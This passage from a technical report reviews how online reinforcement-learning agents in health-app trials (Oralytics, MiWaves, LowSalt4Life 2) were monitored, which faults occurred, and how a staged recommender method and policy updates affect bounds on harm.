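Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, is a well-documented example of an agent that learned while people used it. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, the agent decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a prize.

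The agent's inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed in the past week, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Its reward was based on brushing quality, with a deduction when a prompt was likely to make later prompts less effective. Every Sunday, the system updated one shared policy using data from all participants so far.

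*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team introduced its agent gradually. Ten people tried a pilot version in spring 2023. In the main trial, about five people joined every two weeks and each took part for ten weeks, so only about 25 were using the app at any time. This limited how many people one fault could affect.

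The team sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, could harm participants' experience or the trial's data. Yellow faults interfered with the agent's learning or decisions, and green ones only needed documenting for later analysis. The software emailed engineers about many faults, and staff checked the number of prompts on a dashboard every day. The system also kept the probability of a prompt within a preset range that excluded 0 and 1, so that researchers could later compare moments with and without prompts.

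### What went wrong and what the fallbacks did

Three fallback procedures kept the app running during faults.

| Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service failed for two days, on two occasions | 23 and 24 | Phones used the last schedule of prompts they had saved |
| The service couldn't read its database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The system sent each prompt with a probability of 50 percent |
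| Data on app use were missing, once for six days and once for two | 1 each time | The system left the affected data out of its updates |

The trial had 109 affected person-days, about 2 percent of the total. The saved schedules accounted for most of them. Each morning the service produced a full 70-day schedule, so a phone could continue without the service.

These fallbacks suited a low-risk toothbrushing study, but they would be a poor model for an app that can cause injury. Under the random fallback, people would receive a prompt at half of all decision times on average. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the trial as a whole, they received one in only 34.3 percent of the half-day periods analysed. A fault could therefore increase the number of prompts. Random prompts kept the intervention and data collection going,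 but sending nothing is safer for the activity app.

Saved schedules can also delay an emergency stop. In Oralytics, a participant's phone fetched a new schedule only when the participant opened the app. If the activity app worked the same way, cancelling all prompts wouldn't immediately stop them for people who no longer opened the app, who might be the ones the prompts annoyed most. The activity app should therefore save only a short schedule and stop sending prompts when it expires.

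The monitoring system caught some faults but not others. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had timed out before receiving everyone's schedule and had sent some people a blank one. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent never chose too many prompts or used a probability outside its range. But Gullapalli and colleagues had to exclude ten participants from their analysis because synchronisation problems led phones to deliver messages outside the intended 70 days. Checks on the agent's choices couldn't reveal this delivery fault. An operator who wants to enforce a limit of one prompt a day should therefore check the limit on the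 phone, just before delivery.

The prompts also often came too late. The app scheduled them from the brushing times that participants reported at the start, and never updated those times. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6 percent of the periods with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The software was working as designed, so no alarm would have detected this problem.

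### What the trial found

Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations to find out whether the agent had learned anything. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then compared the agent's estimates with those from the real trial. They found good evidence that the agent had learned to value prompts in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts were ineffective in the morning for people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had opened the app.

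In another situation, the agent seemed to have learned that prompts helped, but simulations in which prompts had no effect produced much the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the agent's estimates would have mistaken a chance pattern for learning.

According to its registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the trial's primary aim is to find out whether prompts improve brushing. Trella and colleagues leave that analysis for later work, and their papers on monitoring record software faults, not the effects of prompts on health. Oralytics is therefore good evidence that a team can supervise a learning agent in a small trial, but it doesn't establish that the agent's prompts were beneficial or harmless. Even if none of the 79 participants came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be almost 4 percent.

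MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a larger, 19-week randomised trial of the Oralytics app that is now under way. Everyone receives ordinary instruction and feedback on their brushing, and one group also receives coaching from an agent that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of its prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues have added a method that learns when each person brushes and reschedules prompts to match. They report that early results from an ongoing randomised trial, probably the same one, agree with their earlier tests of the method.

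### Trials on cannabis use and dietary salt

MiWaves is an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Its agent learned from 122 people for 30 days each in spring 2024, and updated its policy every day. Trella and colleagues had learned from Oralytics that broad alarms leave engineers with a lot to investigate, so they gave MiWaves more specific ones. The software also automatically checked how many prompts each person had received over seven days.

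On the first day, one participant received the decision meant for another, a fault that matters particularly for personalised agents. Staff had removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning service still counted them as active, so the numbering no longer matched. In a toothbrushing or cannabis app, this mistake results in an unsuitable message. In a system that sets insulin doses, it could kill someone, even if each policy was safe for the person it was meant for.

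The service also ran out of memory and crashed, and Ghosh and colleagues report that a programming error made the agent use the wrong time of day. Engineers corrected the error during the study and gave the new version its own number. These faults arose in software around the learning algorithm or in the code that prepared its data. A proof about the policy would not have covered them, so a pilot is worthwhile even for a policy that has passed a test on old records.

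*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. One group has the app alone, and another also receives notifications on arriving at a restaurant or grocery store. For the first two months, the app sends a notification on 80 percent of these occasions. Half of the notification group then continues as before, while the other half gets an agent that learns when notifications work.

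The researchers couldn't measure salt intake at each visit, so the agent's reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that this may become misleading, because someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and the agent would count that success as a failed notification. The design paper doesn't include results on salt intake or harm, but the trial should be informative because it directly compares a learning agent with a fixed policy.

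### Loosening a safety limit over several releases

A recommender has to try new items at some point, but old records contain no user reactions to them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) proposes DEPSUE, a method that introduces such items over a few releases. "Safe" here means that the expected reward, such as the share of recommended songs that people play, stays above a threshold.

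The first policy has to pass a test that uses old records to calculate a lower bound on its reward. The test counts items that the old policy never showed as earning nothing. A policy that gives 10 percent of its recommendations to new items gets no credit for that 10 percent, so the test permits very few new items.

DEPSUE relaxes the restriction if earlier releases did better than required. For release k, the condition is

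$$\hat V_-(\pi_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat V(\pi_j)\ >\ kC$$

The first term is the lower bound for the new policy, and the sum is the reward that earlier releases actually earned. Suppose the old policy's reward is 1 and C is 0.95. If the first release earns 1.05, the second needs a lower bound of only 0.85, because the two then average 0.95. The second release can use this margin to show more new items.

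Kiyohara and colleagues haven't tested the method on live users. One experiment simulated reactions from film ratings, and the other used a collection of labelled documents, with each label standing in for an item. The second experiment included old policies of different quality, and the table compares one release with five.

| Old policy | New items, 1 release | New items, 5 releases | Reward relative to old policy, 1 release | Reward relative to old policy, 5 releases |
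|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9.1% | 10.8% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Medium | 3.2% | 6.7% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Near-optimal | 1.1% | 2.4% | 1.04 | 0.97 |

More releases led to more new items but a lower reward. Kiyohara and colleagues say that DEPSUE met the safety requirement perfectly, but with five releases and a near-optimal old policy, 2 of the 30 runs fell below the threshold. In that setting, a much simpler method recommended more new items than DEPSUE, and none of its runs fell below the threshold. It followed the old policy 95 percent of the time and otherwise picked a new item at random, so 5 percent of its recommendations were new.

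The larger problem is that DEPSUE guarantees an average over releases. That may be acceptable for songs, where a few dull recommendations do little damage. With injuries, the operator could offset harm to later users against the safety of earlier ones. If the activity app's first release caused 0.2 strains per person, the second could cause 0.8 and the average would still be 0.5. An operator who adapts this method to control harm should set a separate limit for each release.

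### When the policy changes after the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the agent followed the same policy with every user. If the agent updates weekly, a year without harm is evidence about a mixture of 52 policies, and next week's may differ from all of them. Trella and colleagues say that researchers can validate such an algorithm only after the trial is over. To deal with this, an operator can freeze the policy, limit how much it changes, or test each update.

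Freezing the policy is the simplest option. If 3,000 people use a frozen policy without harm, the 0.1 percent limit applies directly to similar new users for the same length of time. But a frozen agent can't respond to changes in people's habits, and the evidence weakens as they change. LowSalt4Life 2 may help show how much benefit an operator loses by freezing a policy.

Designers can let the agent adapt within fixed bounds. In HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues kept the probabilities of sending and not sending a suggestion above set minimums. These minimums prevent the agent from settling permanently on one choice and preserve the randomness that later tests need. But a minimum can also force the agent to keep doing something harmful. If the activity app had to send a prompt at least 10 percent of the time, a person who reacted badly to prompts would still receive about 17 over 168 decisions.

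A limit on each decision also gives less protection over many decisions than it seems to. Let p be the share of users harmed under the tested policy, and m the mean squared importance weight of a later policy. If people respond as before, the share harmed under the later policy is at most

$$p+\sqrt{(m-1)\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the tested policy sends a prompt half the time and harms at most 0.1 percent of people. If later versions may use any probability between 45 and 55 percent, m can reach about 5.3 over 168 decisions, which raises the bound on harm to 6.7 percent. If the probability may change at only ten decisions, the bound is about 1.1 percent. These are worst cases, but an operator who wants to apply a test result to later versions can't assume that small changes have small effects. A shield rule, such as a limit of one prompt a day, is more dependable because it holds for every version.

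Testing each update gives the most direct evidence about a changing agent, but it needs enough data between updates. Oralytics had about 25 active participants in any week. Even if none of them were harmed, the upper limit on the harm rate for that week's policy would be about 11 percent, and by then the next update would be due.

The operator can instead keep a frozen policy in use while the agent learns in the background from the same data. Every few months, the operator tests the latest version as a candidate on new records that the agent hasn't learned from. If it passes, it goes through the stages again. This works best with one shared policy. In simulations based on the Oralytics trial, sharing didn't reduce brushing quality, which averaged 69.7 seconds with a shared policy and 69.4 with personal ones.

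LowSalt4Life 2 updates each participant's policy only at months two and four, because visits to shops and restaurants produce data slowly and each update takes a lot of computation. Slower updates would also make safety tests more practical, although that wasn't a reason for the schedule.

Testing updates also requires accurate logs. After each update in Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers recalculated the policy from stored data and checked that it matched the one in use. This can reveal a corrupted update, but not a correctly calculated policy that harms people. In one HeartSteps trial, the system based decisions on estimates of missing step counts and later overwrote the estimates with the real figures. Ghosh and colleagues explain that researchers could then no longer reconstruct how the agent had made those decisions. The records from one stage could not be used to test the next policy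 without the agent's original action probabilities.
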